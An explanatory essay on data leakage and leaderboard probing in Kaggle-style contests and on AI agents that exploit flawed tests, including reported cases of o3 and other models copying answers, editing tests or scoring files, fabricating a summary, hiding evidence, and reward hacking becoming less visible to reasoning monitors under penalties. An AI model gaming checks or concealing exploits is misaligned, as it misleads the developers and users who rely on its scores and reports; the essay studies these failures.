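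Before a price is fixed, a buyer with an urgent deadline has good reason to hide it, since the seller could use it to hold out for more. Once they have a deal, the seller can no longer use the deadline to raise the price, and may turn out to want a quick sale too. The negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa proposed in 1985 that a third party should look for improvements to the deal at this point. He called the improved agreement a post-settlement settlement.

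The experiment paired 344 people online to negotiate the sale of a web domain. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. In half of the experiment, pairs kept the deal they made. In the other half, the model GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately after they had agreed, then combined what it had learned into a new proposal. The proposal replaced the original deal only if both people accepted it.

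Both people accepted in 65 of 75 pairs, only one did in nine pairs, and neither did in one. People who had the model's help rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for the others. They also found the agreement fairer (5.55 against 4.84) and thought the other side was more satisfied.

The model left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs. It mostly added terms that people had not thought to negotiate, such as when the buyer would pay, who would handle the domain transfer, and who would cover the fees. Only 12 of these pairs had added anything to the price in their own deals, and many of those additions merely restated the price or who would own the domain.

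Earlier software for the same purpose did much worse. Yang and Nyarko cite a study of the negotiation system *Inspire* in which only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it. *Inspire* users had to reopen the negotiation themselves, while users of the new system gave a short interview and answered yes or no. The two results aren't fully comparable because the older study measured whether deals improved and the new one counted acceptances.

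Yang and Nyarko take acceptance as a sign that at least one side gained and neither lost, but it is imperfect evidence. Participants knew that their bonus depended on the whole agreement, including terms other than the price, so they had a reason to accept almost any sensible addition. The people without the model's help also had no interview, so some of the other group's extra satisfaction may have come from the attention or from the promise of a deal that was good for both sides. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge this second problem and note that they tested only one scenario, with small stakes.

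Someone could still try to mislead the neutral model. A seller might tell it that a quick transfer would be very inconvenient, when it would be no trouble for him, hoping to get free publicity in return. This is feigned interest again, this time aimed at the model. The damage is limited because the other side can always refuse and keep the original deal.

But the original deal may have been reached through a bluff. If Maya's agent gets the coat for $900 by understating her limit, a neutral model that doesn't change the price will add delivery terms and let her keep the $100. In Erdogan and colleagues' experiments, the mediator came in before the agents had agreed on anything, so no earlier bluff had set the terms. But using a mediator that early would require people to reveal their limits while the price was still open.

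An invented offer would put the neutral model in a harder position. Suppose Maya admits in her private interview that the other offer at $850 never existed. That means the seller agreed to the price because of a lie, and the model has a duty to the seller too. Telling the seller would break the confidentiality that made Maya speak freely. But if the model says nothing and improves the delivery terms, it helps complete a deal that the seller might have grounds to cancel.

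## Data leakage in Kaggle competitions

The organiser of a data-science competition hides the answers from all entrants, and an entrant who finds them can win without solving the problem.

Kaggle has run prediction competitions since 2010. A sponsor, such as a bank or a charity, supplies a problem, some data and usually prize money. Entrants get a training set, which includes the right answers, and a test set, which doesn't. They use the training set to build a model that finds patterns in the examples, then submit its predictions for the test set. Kaggle compares the predictions with the hidden answers and ranks the entrants by score.

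Entrants can submit many times, so Kaggle divides the test set into two parts. Scores on one part appear on a public leaderboard during the contest. Scores on the other part stay secret until the end, when they form the private leaderboard and decide who wins. An entrant who has merely tuned a model to the public scores should therefore drop in the final ranking.

### How answers leak

Data leakage occurs when a dataset or scoring system contains information that gives away the answers but would be missing in real use. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes leaks from more than a decade of Kaggle contests. In one, entrants had to find simulated alien signals in radio telescope data. The organisers had processed the files one category at a time without resetting the timestamps, so entrants could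 sort the files by creation time. They had also generated the fake signals at a lower numerical precision than the background, which shifted the signals' averages slightly but detectably.

Row order can also leak answers. In June 2026, an entrant on Zindi, an African platform similar to Kaggle, reported that the organisers of a contest on identifying fish ponds had apparently sorted their data by answer before splitting it. According to *Critical Data Leakage* (BigZ, 2026), anyone could get a perfect score without training a model. In an earlier Zindi contest on mapping agricultural plastic, identifiers leaked the answers because the organisers had numbered the test rows in sequence (*Data Leakage in Test set*, 2024).

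Duplicated records are a common problem in forecasting contests. If two series overlap, the training data for one may include the period that entrants must predict for the other. Answers can also come from outside the contest. An earlier research paper had described and graphed the test data for an earthquake prediction contest, and a few teams found the paper.

A model built on a leak is useless to the sponsor because the leaked information won't be available when the sponsor uses the model. DataRobot, a company that sells machine-learning software, gives the example of a bank that wants to predict which loans will go unpaid. If the data records whether the bank later called in a debt collector, a model can predict defaults almost perfectly. But the bank doesn't have that information when it decides whether to lend. As *tsdataleaks* (2024) notes, such models look highly accurate in the competition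 but become inaccurate outside it.

Entrants can exploit a leak without intending to. A model trained with the debt-collector column will rely on it because it predicts the outcome so well, and the person who built the model may never notice. This is a mistake, and it becomes gamesmanship when an entrant recognises the leak and uses it anyway.

### How a score can reveal the answers

Even a perfectly prepared test set can leak, because each score reveals something about the hidden answers. Many contests use log-loss, which rewards confident predictions that turn out right and heavily penalises confident ones that turn out wrong. For a yes-or-no question, let *y* be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and let *p* be the predicted probability of yes. The loss, as DrivenData's *Problem description* defines it for one of that platform's contests, is

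−(*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*))

The score is the average loss over all the questions, and lower is better. If a test has two questions and an entrant predicts 0.8 for one and 0.6 for the other, only four scores are possible.

| Answer to the question predicted at 0.8 | Answer to the question predicted at 0.6 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.37 |
| Yes | No | 0.57 |
| No | Yes | 1.06 |
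| No | No | 1.26 |

One submission therefore reveals both answers. The trick depends on unequal predictions. If the entrant had predicted 0.8 for both, they could tell from a score of 0.92 that one answer was yes and the other no, but not which was which.

In 2017, Jacob Whitehill of Worcester Polytechnic Institute used this method in a Kaggle contest on cervical cancer screening, which he describes in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (2018). Entrants had to assign 512 test images to three categories and could submit up to five times a day. Whitehill mostly worked on six images at a time. He gave each category a probability of one third for every image he had not yet reached, which adds the same known amount to the score whatever the answer is. Six images with three categories have 3^6 = 729 possible sets of answers, and he chose predictions that gave each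 set a clearly different score. He couldn't find predictions that worked for seven images, because some of the scores were too close together.

Whitehill worked out all 512 answers in fewer than 100 submissions and got a perfect score, without downloading the training images or training a classifier. He ranked fourth of 848 entrants in the first stage, behind others who had reached a perfect score earlier. That stage was mostly for letting entrants see how they were doing. The final ranking used a larger test set that included the 512 images as only a quarter of the total, and Whitehill fell to 225th, with no chance of winning any of the $100,000 in prizes.

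Whitehill calls this cheating, although he stayed within the submission limit. *Leaderboard probing and examples of rare data leaks*, a lesson by leading Kaggle competitors, calls extracting the public answers "usually pretty harmless". That description seems fair when different answers decide the prizes, though the practice misleads rivals about how they are doing. Whitehill also points out that even a temporary high ranking might impress an employer.

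Probing the public leaderboard does more harm when it reveals private answers. If all the rows for one customer have the same answer and are split between the public and private parts of the test set, an entrant can change the predictions for that customer and work out the private answers from the public score. The same lesson explains how to find the overall share of yes answers. If an entrant predicts 0.2 for every row and gets a log loss of 0.50, about 20% of the answers are yes, because the loss is 1.61 on each yes and 0.22 on each no, and 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.8 × 0.22 is about 0.50. In a contest on duplicate questions from Quora, entrants used this method to adjust their training data and greatly improved their scores. The lecturer hopes that such probing will one day disappear from competitions.

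*The Ladder* (2015), by Blum and Hardt, explains that Kaggle mainly counters these attacks by limiting how often entrants can submit and, to some extent, how precise the reported scores are. Someone with many accounts can get around the submission limit. In May 2026 a Zindi user noticed eight accounts that had appeared on the same day, made the maximum of ten submissions each, and got very similar high scores (*How to catch a cheater?* (2026)). Blum and Hardt's solution reports a new score only if it clearly beats the entrant's previous best, but Whitehill knew of no contest that used it.

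Ordinary repeated submissions seem to do much less damage than deliberate attacks. Sculley and colleagues cite research showing that public rankings on Kaggle predicted private ones very well, even with thousands of teams. The risk is greater with small test sets. By 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning contest for AI systems, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 tasks, and acknowledged this risk (*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026)).

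### Two teams that looked up the answers

From November 2010 to January 2011, Kaggle ran a contest on predicting links in a social network. The data contained about 7.2 million links between users, with random numbers in place of their names. Entrants were given another 8,960 links and had to identify which were real. The organisers had made up half of them.

During the contest, participants learned on the forum that the data came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011), in *Link Prediction by De-anonymization*, describe how their team downloaded the contacts of two million Flickr users and matched them to the numbered users in the contest. They started with the most popular accounts, comparing how much each pair's followers overlapped. In a blog post with the same title (2011), Narayanan recalls staring at these figures for a couple of hours before he wrote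 down the first matches. Starting from ten matched accounts, a program then matched more users whose contacts it had already matched.

The team could then look up 64.7% of the test links on Flickr, with about 95% accuracy. It predicted the rest with machine learning, training its model partly on answers it had looked up. It won with a score of 0.981. The score is the chance that an entry ranks a random real link above a random fake one. Will Cukierski and two teammates came second with 0.969, using prediction alone.

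The rules apparently did not forbid outside data, since Narayanan and colleagues recommended afterwards that future contests restrict it. But the organisers had hidden the users' names to prevent cheating and, according to KDnuggets' *Defeating Machine Learning* (2011), had intended entrants to use machine learning. The tactic was therefore gamesmanship when the team began. Once it had a clear lead, the team told the organisers what it was doing and offered to withdraw. The organisers found the method acceptable and noted its novelty. KDnuggets also praised the team for winning "in a dramatic style".

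The winners said they wanted to draw attention to the risk of such attacks, and Narayanan added that the contest was "too juicy to pass up". They admitted that looking up answers undermined the contest's purpose of advancing machine learning. The organisers' approval made the win legitimate, but it also kept the runners-up out of first place. Cukierski later joined Kaggle and co-wrote the paper on leaks with Sculley.

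PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, was displeased when a team looked up the answers to its prediction contest. In the contest, which ended in March 2019, about 2,000 teams tried to predict how quickly pets would find homes. PetFinder.my (2019) announced prizes totalling RM 100,000 and said it would work with the winners to help shelters and rescuers around the world.

A team called BestPetting won the $10,000 first prize in PetFinder.my's Kaggle competition. Nine months later, Benjamin Minixhofer, who had come sixth, was helping PetFinder.my use the winning entries when he found test answers hidden in BestPetting's code. The team had probably scraped them from the website or from Kaggle. It had encoded them in what looked like random row identifiers, and disguised the code that read them with ordinary names such as "get_dict". It used the answers for only one pet in ten so that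 its results would not look too good. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports Minixhofer's estimate that the team would have come about 100th without the answers.

In January 2020 Kaggle disqualified the team for fraudulently obtaining and hiding test data. It permanently banned Pavel Pleskov, one of its highest-ranked competitors, because the evidence pointed to him as the main culprit. He also lost his job at the software company H2O.ai. He apologised, said he would return the prize money, and said he had wanted ranking points rather than cash. Many data scientists were shocked by how much work had gone into the deception. PetFinder.my's founder accused the team of defrauding a charity contest for financial gain.

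Minixhofer blamed part of the problem on a loophole in Kaggle's rules. Winning solutions had to be open source, but winners only had to give their code an open-source licence, not publish it, so their rivals could not inspect it.

Both teams seem to have matched test rows to a public website, and the 2011 team matched them much more thoroughly. More importantly, the 2011 team told the organisers before the contest ended, whereas BestPetting hid its method and accepted the prize. If BestPetting had told PetFinder.my, the site could have chosen whether to accept the entry. It might reasonably have rejected it, since it wanted a working model and this one contained the answers. Narayanan and colleagues had warned that a less scrupulous team could use looked-up answers to close a small gap and hide them in a complicated model, where a review of the code might miss them.

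### Leaks that many entrants used

In 2018 the Spanish bank Santander offered $60,000 for the best predictions of the value of its customers' transactions. It gave entrants almost 5,000 unlabelled columns of data, with the rows and columns in random order. Hundreds of entrants got stuck at an error of 1.6 to 1.7 before one reached 0.70. One entrant, Muir (2019), sums up the reaction as "Leak! Competitors revolt!" in the talk *Beating The Best*.

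The columns turned out to hold each customer's history in shuffled order. After entrants restored the order, neighbouring rows showed the same values shifted sideways by a step or two. The number they had to predict for one row often appeared in another row, as part of the same customer's later history. Some entrants published code, others adopted it, and groups of similar scores spread across the leaderboard.

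The organisers announced that they could not disclose the methods or the extent of any leak, and that Santander had decided "to continue to run the competition as is". This effectively allowed competitors to use the leak, whatever the written rules had said.

Muir defends part of what the entrants did, arguing that working out how a bank's data came about is good analysis and that a model built on properly ordered histories is simpler and easier to explain. He is right about restoring the order, though Santander presumably knew it already, since somebody had to shuffle the data. But his argument doesn't justify reading a customer's future from another row, because the bank won't have that row when it needs a prediction.

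In 2025, the trading firm DRW ran a contest to predict movements in cryptocurrency prices from about 780 unnamed columns and a few named ones. The score was the correlation between predictions and results, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for guesswork. An entrant's forum post, *95% Accuracy notebooks in the recent DRW Crypto Market Prediction Kaggle Comptetition*, reports that DRW responded to a leak by invalidating every submission a few weeks before the end, because of "malpractices", and replacing the dataset.

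Soon 260 entrants had scores above 0.9 again. The poster's best model scored 0.07, and the leading public entry, at about 0.95, combined other people's submissions. The poster suspected that entrants had found a way to see future prices in the new data too. Another forum member later saw that the top score had fallen to about 0.16, so DRW or Kaggle seems to have removed the impossible results.

DRW evidently treated use of the leak as a breach, while Santander allowed it. The beginner who posted about the DRW competition was puzzled by the high scores and had missed the organisers' discussion of them. Someone in that position could easily have copied the leading public entry without realising that it relied on a leak. Replacing the data protected DRW from paying for a worthless model, but it also undid the work of entrants who had done nothing wrong.

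### Publishing a leak

Kaggle's rules generally forbid entrants to share code privately outside their team but let them publish it to everyone. Someone who finds a leak must therefore keep it secret, tell the organisers, or post it on the forum, which is the custom. BigZ posted one a day after the fish-pond contest opened, when the organisers still had two months to fix the data. The entrant who found the sequential identifiers first used them to get a perfect score, and announced it six days before that contest closed. On another platform, AIcrowd, rivals were discussing a suspiciously good score when the organisers explained that the entrant had reported the score himself and that they would remove it (*Target leakage?*).

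Some competitors publish the leaks they find, even though this gives up a private advantage. Sculley and colleagues say that competitors often care more about recognition for sharing useful ideas than about prizes. Pleskov's explanation suggests that the same desire for status can also lead someone to cheat. The Kaggle team also argues that thousands of entrants examining the same data will find a leak quickly and share it. That is plausible for a flaw in data that everybody has, but examining the shared data did not help with BestPetting, whose stolen answers were in code that rivals could not see.

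A dispute on Zindi in February 2025 shows that people who agree that leaks should be disclosed can still disagree about whether to use them. Four days before the end of a $10,000 contest on predicting floods in South Africa, an entrant called snow noticed that the order of the locations helped predict which had flooded. In *What is Zindi's general policy regarding leak?* (2025), snow accused the leading teams of knowingly using this. They denied it, pointing out that they had shuffled the data and left out the row numbers, so their models could not have learned the pattern. Snow apologised, published code that applied the leak to any submission, and proposed that the organisers let everyone use it.

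Other entrants thanked snow for sharing the leak, but several thought that using it was wrong. One argued that it defeated the purpose of the contest, which was to build a model that worked in new places. Entrants also disagreed about what counted as the leak. The organisers had announced that each location could flood on at most one of 730 days, so an entrant could fairly scale a location's daily probabilities to fit this. Using row order to decide which locations had flooded was harder to defend. In the end, snow and at least one other entrant chose not to enter any submission that used the leak.

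The usual argument for using a published leak is that competitors have no real choice. In the Santander contest, an entrant who ignored the leak had more than twice the error of the first to reach 0.70, and better modelling was unlikely to close that gap. Abstaining would not have helped the bank either, because whoever won would still have used the leak. Most entrants would probably have preferred a contest without the leak, but each did better by using it, which put them in something like a prisoner's dilemma.

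This is a good defence once the host has decided to let a leak stand, as Santander did. It is weaker while the host is still deciding, because entrants can hold back their leaked submissions until they get an answer. In the Zindi contest, snow and the other entrant did not have to use the leak, though they may have given up places in the ranking. The defence doesn't apply to BestPetting, because its rivals weren't using the hidden answers.

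Late disclosure also has a drawback, since it gives entrants who still have submissions and free time an advantage over those who have neither. Snow expected Kaggle users to vote down a leak published so late, but another entrant disagreed and said that Kaggle usually extended the deadline. Disclosing the leak and extending the deadline seems fairer than keeping it secret, which would leave the advantage with whoever found the leak first.

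### Who bears the cost

Exploiting a leak hurts rival teams most directly. BestPetting took a prize and a ranking that belonged to other teams, which had to wait nine months for a correction. When everyone knows about a leak, the loss is smaller but affects more people, because those who spent weeks on a model that doesn't use the leak find that their work no longer matters.

When entrants exploit leaked data, the sponsor pays for a model that doesn't work. The sponsor is partly responsible if it prepared the data badly, as Santander did, and it can often prevent the problem by scoring entries on results that only become known after the deadline. In CAFA 5, a contest with 1,625 teams, entrants predicted the functions of proteins that no laboratory had yet determined, and the organisers scored the predictions months later using new research. PetFinder.my could have used pets listed after the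 deadline, whose outcomes no person or AI agent could have looked up. Waiting for those outcomes would have taken less time than the nine months it took to discover the fraud.

People who rely on the winning model may suffer the most serious harm, and they have no say in the contest. The organisers could be generous in 2011 partly because nobody planned to use the Flickr predictions for anything important. The stakes are higher in a medical contest. Sculley and colleagues mention skin images in which someone had drawn a circle around a worrying spot. A model that learned to look for the circle would get an excellent score, but it could miss the spot on a patient whose doctor had not yet noticed it.

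## AI agents that exploit flaws in tests and contests

Programs score many tests of AI agents without a person watching. In one such test, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to complete several tasks and save its answers, but the file that should have contained an article to summarise was empty. The model read the scoring program and saw that it checked only the format of the answers. It then invented a summary, which scored as well as a real one would have.

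Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner built this test and seven others to study specification gaming, also called reward hacking (*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, 2026). They define it as an action that scores highly but that the model's developers or users did not intend. The term is broader than gamesmanship because it also includes actions that break a written rule.

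The trick worked because a simple program can't easily judge whether a summary is accurate, so this one checked something easier. Reinforcement learning can make such tricks more common, because it strengthens any behavior that raises the score, including tricks as well as real skill. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after this kind of training. In every pair, the trained model exploited flaws 32% to 170% more often. The average increase was larger in coding tasks (301%) than in the others (43%), perhaps because much of the training used coding problems. Some of the increase reflects greater ability, since before the training the models sometimes made too little progress on a task to exploit its flaws.

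An agent can pass a test without doing the task if it remembers the answers from training, finds them during the test, or interferes with the scoring.

### Answers absorbed in training

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. For each bug, an agent receives a description and the code from before the bug was fixed, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI published the set in 2024, and AI companies widely used it to show how well their models could program. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended that other developers do the same.

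OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that models had seen some of the answers. The bugs and their fixes are public, so they easily end up in training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. In some cases, each could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement word for word. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a problem's identification number.

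The other reason is that many of the hidden tests were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. In one, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. If none of the faulty problems could be solved fairly, an agent without inside knowledge could score at most about 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

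Remembering an answer is neither cheating nor gamesmanship on a model's part, because the model did not choose its training data and may be unable to trace an idea to its source. GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had added a certain option, and used this to work out what the hidden tests would check. A programmer who knew the software well might have done the same. But a company that deliberately trained a model on the answers, then advertised its score as evidence of skill, would mislead its customers even if no rule forbade the training.

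The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later reported that the share of its public problems solved by leading models had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Much of that may be real progress, but it's impossible to tell how much from the rising score alone.

### Answers found during the test

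CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its own tests for cheating. Some models had looked up walkthroughs for hacking challenges online. Others, when asked to fix a bug, had looked up newer versions of the code. Public projects keep a history of their changes, so when a test uses an old bug, the fix is usually in the later history for the agent to find.

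Outside a test, a programmer who discovers that a project has already fixed a bug should normally use that fix instead of writing another. But in a test of whether an agent can fix bugs, a copied fix is very little evidence that it can. Copying from a later version of the project is cheating if the rules forbid it, but if the rules don't cover it, it is gamesmanship, much like using a leak in a Kaggle contest.

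MLE-bench tests AI agents on tasks from 75 past Kaggle competitions. According to *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026), it splits each competition's original training data into a new training set and a private test set. The original training data included the answers, so an agent that found those files online could look up the answers to the new test.

*MLE-bench* (2024) prohibits agents from viewing solutions online and requires them to build a separate model to make predictions, rather than write predictions from their own knowledge. An agent that fills in answers it remembers from training is therefore cheating, although it is not at fault for remembering them.

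GPT-4o checks the agent's logs for three violations: writing predictions by hand, calling another language model for help, and trying to reach unauthorised resources. Another program compares the agent's code with the top 50 public notebooks from the same competition. If the code is more than 60% similar to any of them, the researchers disqualify the attempt and flag it for review.

These checks are better at catching close copying than borrowed ideas. An agent may pass if it rewrites a winning solution in its own style. It may also fail without having looked anything up, if it learned the solution in training and reproduces it closely. The log check can help distinguish the two cases if the logs record everything the agent did.

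In other machine-learning tests, agents have used data in ways they were not supposed to. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes a task whose rules required agents to train on one file and evaluate on another. Some agents also trained on the evaluation file, and others used patterns across the whole batch of cases being scored. These entries took the top places in the ranking. The paper also cites *DeltaML-Bench*, in which agents try to improve published research code. One family of agent set-ups gamed that task in up to 47.9% of cases.

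### Interference with the scoring

In a 2025 study by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, language models had to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them, and had access to the files that recorded the game. According to the summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before acting, edited the files in a substantial share of games instead of losing. These models included OpenAI's o1-preview and o3, and DeepSeek R1. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried this kind of workaround only after the prompt hinted that normal play would fail.

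Critics replied that the instructions never forbade editing the files, and that a programmer testing Stockfish might edit them innocently. No human opponent lost anything, but the task was to win at chess, and on Suits's account of games, a player who rearranges the pieces between moves has not won a game of chess. The rules of chess applied even though nobody repeated them, so editing the files was closer to cheating than to gamesmanship. The critics' objection is stronger for the models that needed a hint, because a prompt saying that normal play will fail could easily sound like an invitation to try something else.

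*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports more practical examples. When METR asked o3 to write a faster version of a program, o3's code copied the correct answer from the scoring system instead of calculating it, and stopped the system from measuring the code's speed properly. In another task, o3 replaced part of the scoring program so that every answer would pass.

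METR found such exploits in only 0.7% of o3's runs on its large set of general software tasks. They were more than 43 times as common in a set of machine-learning research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one of these tasks, o3 eventually tried to exploit the scoring in every run. METR suggests that seeing the whole scoring program may have made these tasks easier for o3 to exploit and given it the idea.

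After o3 proposed the trick with the copied answer, METR asked whether the plan followed the user's intention. o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. This suggests that it had not simply misunderstood what the user wanted. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its exploits did match the user's intentions.

METR also changed the instructions for one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still planned an exploit in 14 of 20 runs. METR acknowledges that this story was somewhat contrived, so the model might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

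People who took METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who used an exploit like these. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because people had easier ways to cheat. For example, they could start the clock late, which METR occasionally saw.

More recent models have behaved in similar ways. For an assessment described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* recounts two incidents from METR's findings, too few to show how often this happens. In the first, an Anthropic agent used a loophole although its instructions forbade cheating and workarounds. In the second, an OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use certain software, then added code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its answer. The second is plainly cheating,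 because the model broke an explicit instruction and hid the breach.

### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

A score usually doesn't show whether an agent did the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using coding tests that no correct program can pass. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that identifies prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The researchers told agents to follow the instructions when the two conflicted, so any agent that passed had violated the instructions.

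The researchers altered two benchmarks, one of short programming problems and one based on SWE-bench Verified, which involves larger projects. In one version of each, they changed the expected result of a single test. In the other, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They removed any altered SWE-bench tests that the original fix could still pass.

The table shows how often two models passed the version with contradictory tests.

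| Condition | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Short problems, loose instructions | Over 85% | Over 85% |
| Short problems, strict instructions | 1% | 33% |
| Larger projects, strict instructions | 54% | 49% |
| Larger projects, strict instructions and an option to call for a person | 9% | 12% |

All the instructions forbade editing the tests. The strict ones also told the agent to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, rather than tailor its code to pass it. Claude models mostly passed by editing the tests anyway. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

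Zhong and colleagues count all of this as cheating. That seems too harsh for the loosest instructions, which were to follow the description and pass every test, because the agent could not do both. The 54% is better evidence of cheating, because in that case GPT-5 had exact instructions for handling a faulty test and often did not follow them.

The wording mattered much more in *ImpossibleBench* than in METR's experiment. One likely reason is that METR's instructions were general, while the strict instructions in *ImpossibleBench* described the situation and gave the agent something else to do. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that forbidding a specific exploit could work well. In their sales test, an agent could meet its quota only by recording invalid sales, and forbidding this reduced it almost to zero. This approach worked less well in their coding tests, and it requires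 whoever writes the instructions to think of the exploit first, which is often the hard part.

Restricting agents' access to the tests can also reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful exploits almost disappeared, but the agents also did worse on the ordinary, solvable version of the benchmark. Letting agents read but not edit the tests preserved their performance. This reduced cheating most in models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, that usually cheated by editing tests, but it did not stop other kinds of cheating.

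The researchers also asked Claude models to look for cheating in the records of successful runs. These monitors caught 86 to 89% of the cheating in the short problems but only 42 to 65% in the larger projects. In one case the monitors missed, Claude Opus 4.1 had written code to satisfy a faulty test and said that this kept the software compatible with older versions. The researchers could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

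### Whether the test's author is to blame

Arguably, whoever wrote the test is at fault when an agent exploits it, because the agent is only doing what the test rewards. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, partly agrees and says that a test's tasks and scoring must capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming. OpenAI's audit also shows that test writers often fail to do this, even though three experts had reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified.

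The reply is convincing when the instructions don't cover the case or contradict each other. One METR task allowed only a few basic operations, but its scoring program did not always detect forbidden ones. Models often used them and scored very well. METR left this task out of some of its counts because it couldn't tell whether the models were exploiting the scoring or had forgotten the rule. A better scoring program would have settled the matter.

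The argument that the author failed to make the intention clear is much less convincing when the agent knows what the author wanted, as when it has written that its plan goes against the user's intention. The author may have been careless in leaving the scoring program unprotected, just as Santander was careless with its data, but that did not give the agent permission to exploit it. Similarly, PetFinder.my had left the answers on a public website, but that does not excuse BestPetting for using them.

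As in Kaggle contests, exploiting a flawed test also harms people who had no part in writing it. A company might choose a coding agent for its high benchmark score, then find that it edits failing tests instead of fixing bugs.

Developers share the blame, since they decide which behaviour to reward in training. An exploit isn't acceptable just because the test's author or the developer is responsible, but the remedy depends on who is. If the agent exploited an honest ambiguity, the author should fix the test and run it again. If it ignored a clear instruction, fixing the test wouldn't explain why.

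### Reporting the flaw or asking first

The team that looked up Flickr links in 2011 told the organisers, who could then decide whether the method was acceptable. An agent that reports a flaw likewise lets the test's author discard the score, repair the test or accept the shortcut as a legitimate solution.

Letting agents flag a faulty task for a person and stop seems to be a practical remedy for cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, agents normally had to continue after a failed attempt. When Zhong and colleagues gave them this option, GPT-5's cheating rate in the larger projects fell from 54% to 9%, though the drop was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the ordinary version of the tasks fell only slightly, so the agents were not using the option mainly to avoid hard work.

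Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found something similar in the test with the missing article. When they told agents to skip any task they couldn't complete, Grok 4 invented an answer in 7% of runs and every other model in less than 3%. Giving agents a way out of the task helped less in the coding tests. An empty file clearly contains nothing to summarise, but an agent may take a wrong test as a sign that it has misunderstood the problem.

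These experiments explicitly invited agents to report flaws, so they don't show that agents would do so unprompted. They do suggest that agents sometimes exploit flaws because they see no acceptable way to fail. If a test gives credit only for passing, an agent that successfully exploits a flaw scores higher than one that honestly reports it.

Reporting an exploit after using it is less helpful, but it still matters. o3's code comments openly described how it avoided the work METR had set, so anyone who read them would know to ignore the score. But the score alone would mislead a user who hadn't read the comments, so an agent should put the warning in its final answer, next to the result it affects.

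Asking before taking a shortcut is better when someone is available to answer, because they can approve or refuse it first. A programmer might let an agent copy a later fix, while a researcher testing the agent would refuse. If nobody is available, the agent can follow the stated purpose of the task and report what it couldn't do.

Telling agents the purpose of a test does not reliably change their behaviour. The rules in *Identical Runs, Different Results* stated that performance on hidden data was what mattered, but some agents still trained on the evaluation file. METR's story about scientists explained why the result was important, and o3 still planned an exploit in most runs. A shortcut deserves harsher criticism when the agent was told the purpose than when the test asked only for the highest score, because the agent cannot claim that the rules left the purpose unclear.

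### Penalties that make exploits harder to see

Developers could train models to stop using exploits by penalising their use, but they would first have to detect it. They could do this by reading a model's written reasoning. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR used a language model to search o3's reasoning from 2,752 of METR's earlier requests. The cases that the language model ranked as most suspicious contained reasoning about exploits. However, METR warned that penalising whatever a monitor catches could teach a model to exploit flaws more subtly.

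*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives evidence from a small training run that was not part of any released model. Over the run, words associated with exploits became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggested exploits became 26% more common. The share of exploits that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

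If exploits increased by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. This estimate is rough because Google measured signs of exploits in the solutions and may have counted them differently when it calculated the silent share. It still suggests that the penalty affected the model's writing far more than its behavior.

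In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning exploits at about the same rate, so the penalty is probably why it stopped mentioning them in the other run. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

METR suggests using a monitor to find exploits and then fixing the scoring program, without penalizing the model for using them. Each fix removes the reward for that exploit, whether or not the model mentions it. Fixing flaws this way is slower than applying a penalty because someone has to understand each one, but it gives the model no reason to hide what it is doing.

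## Whether AI agents should meet a stricter standard than people

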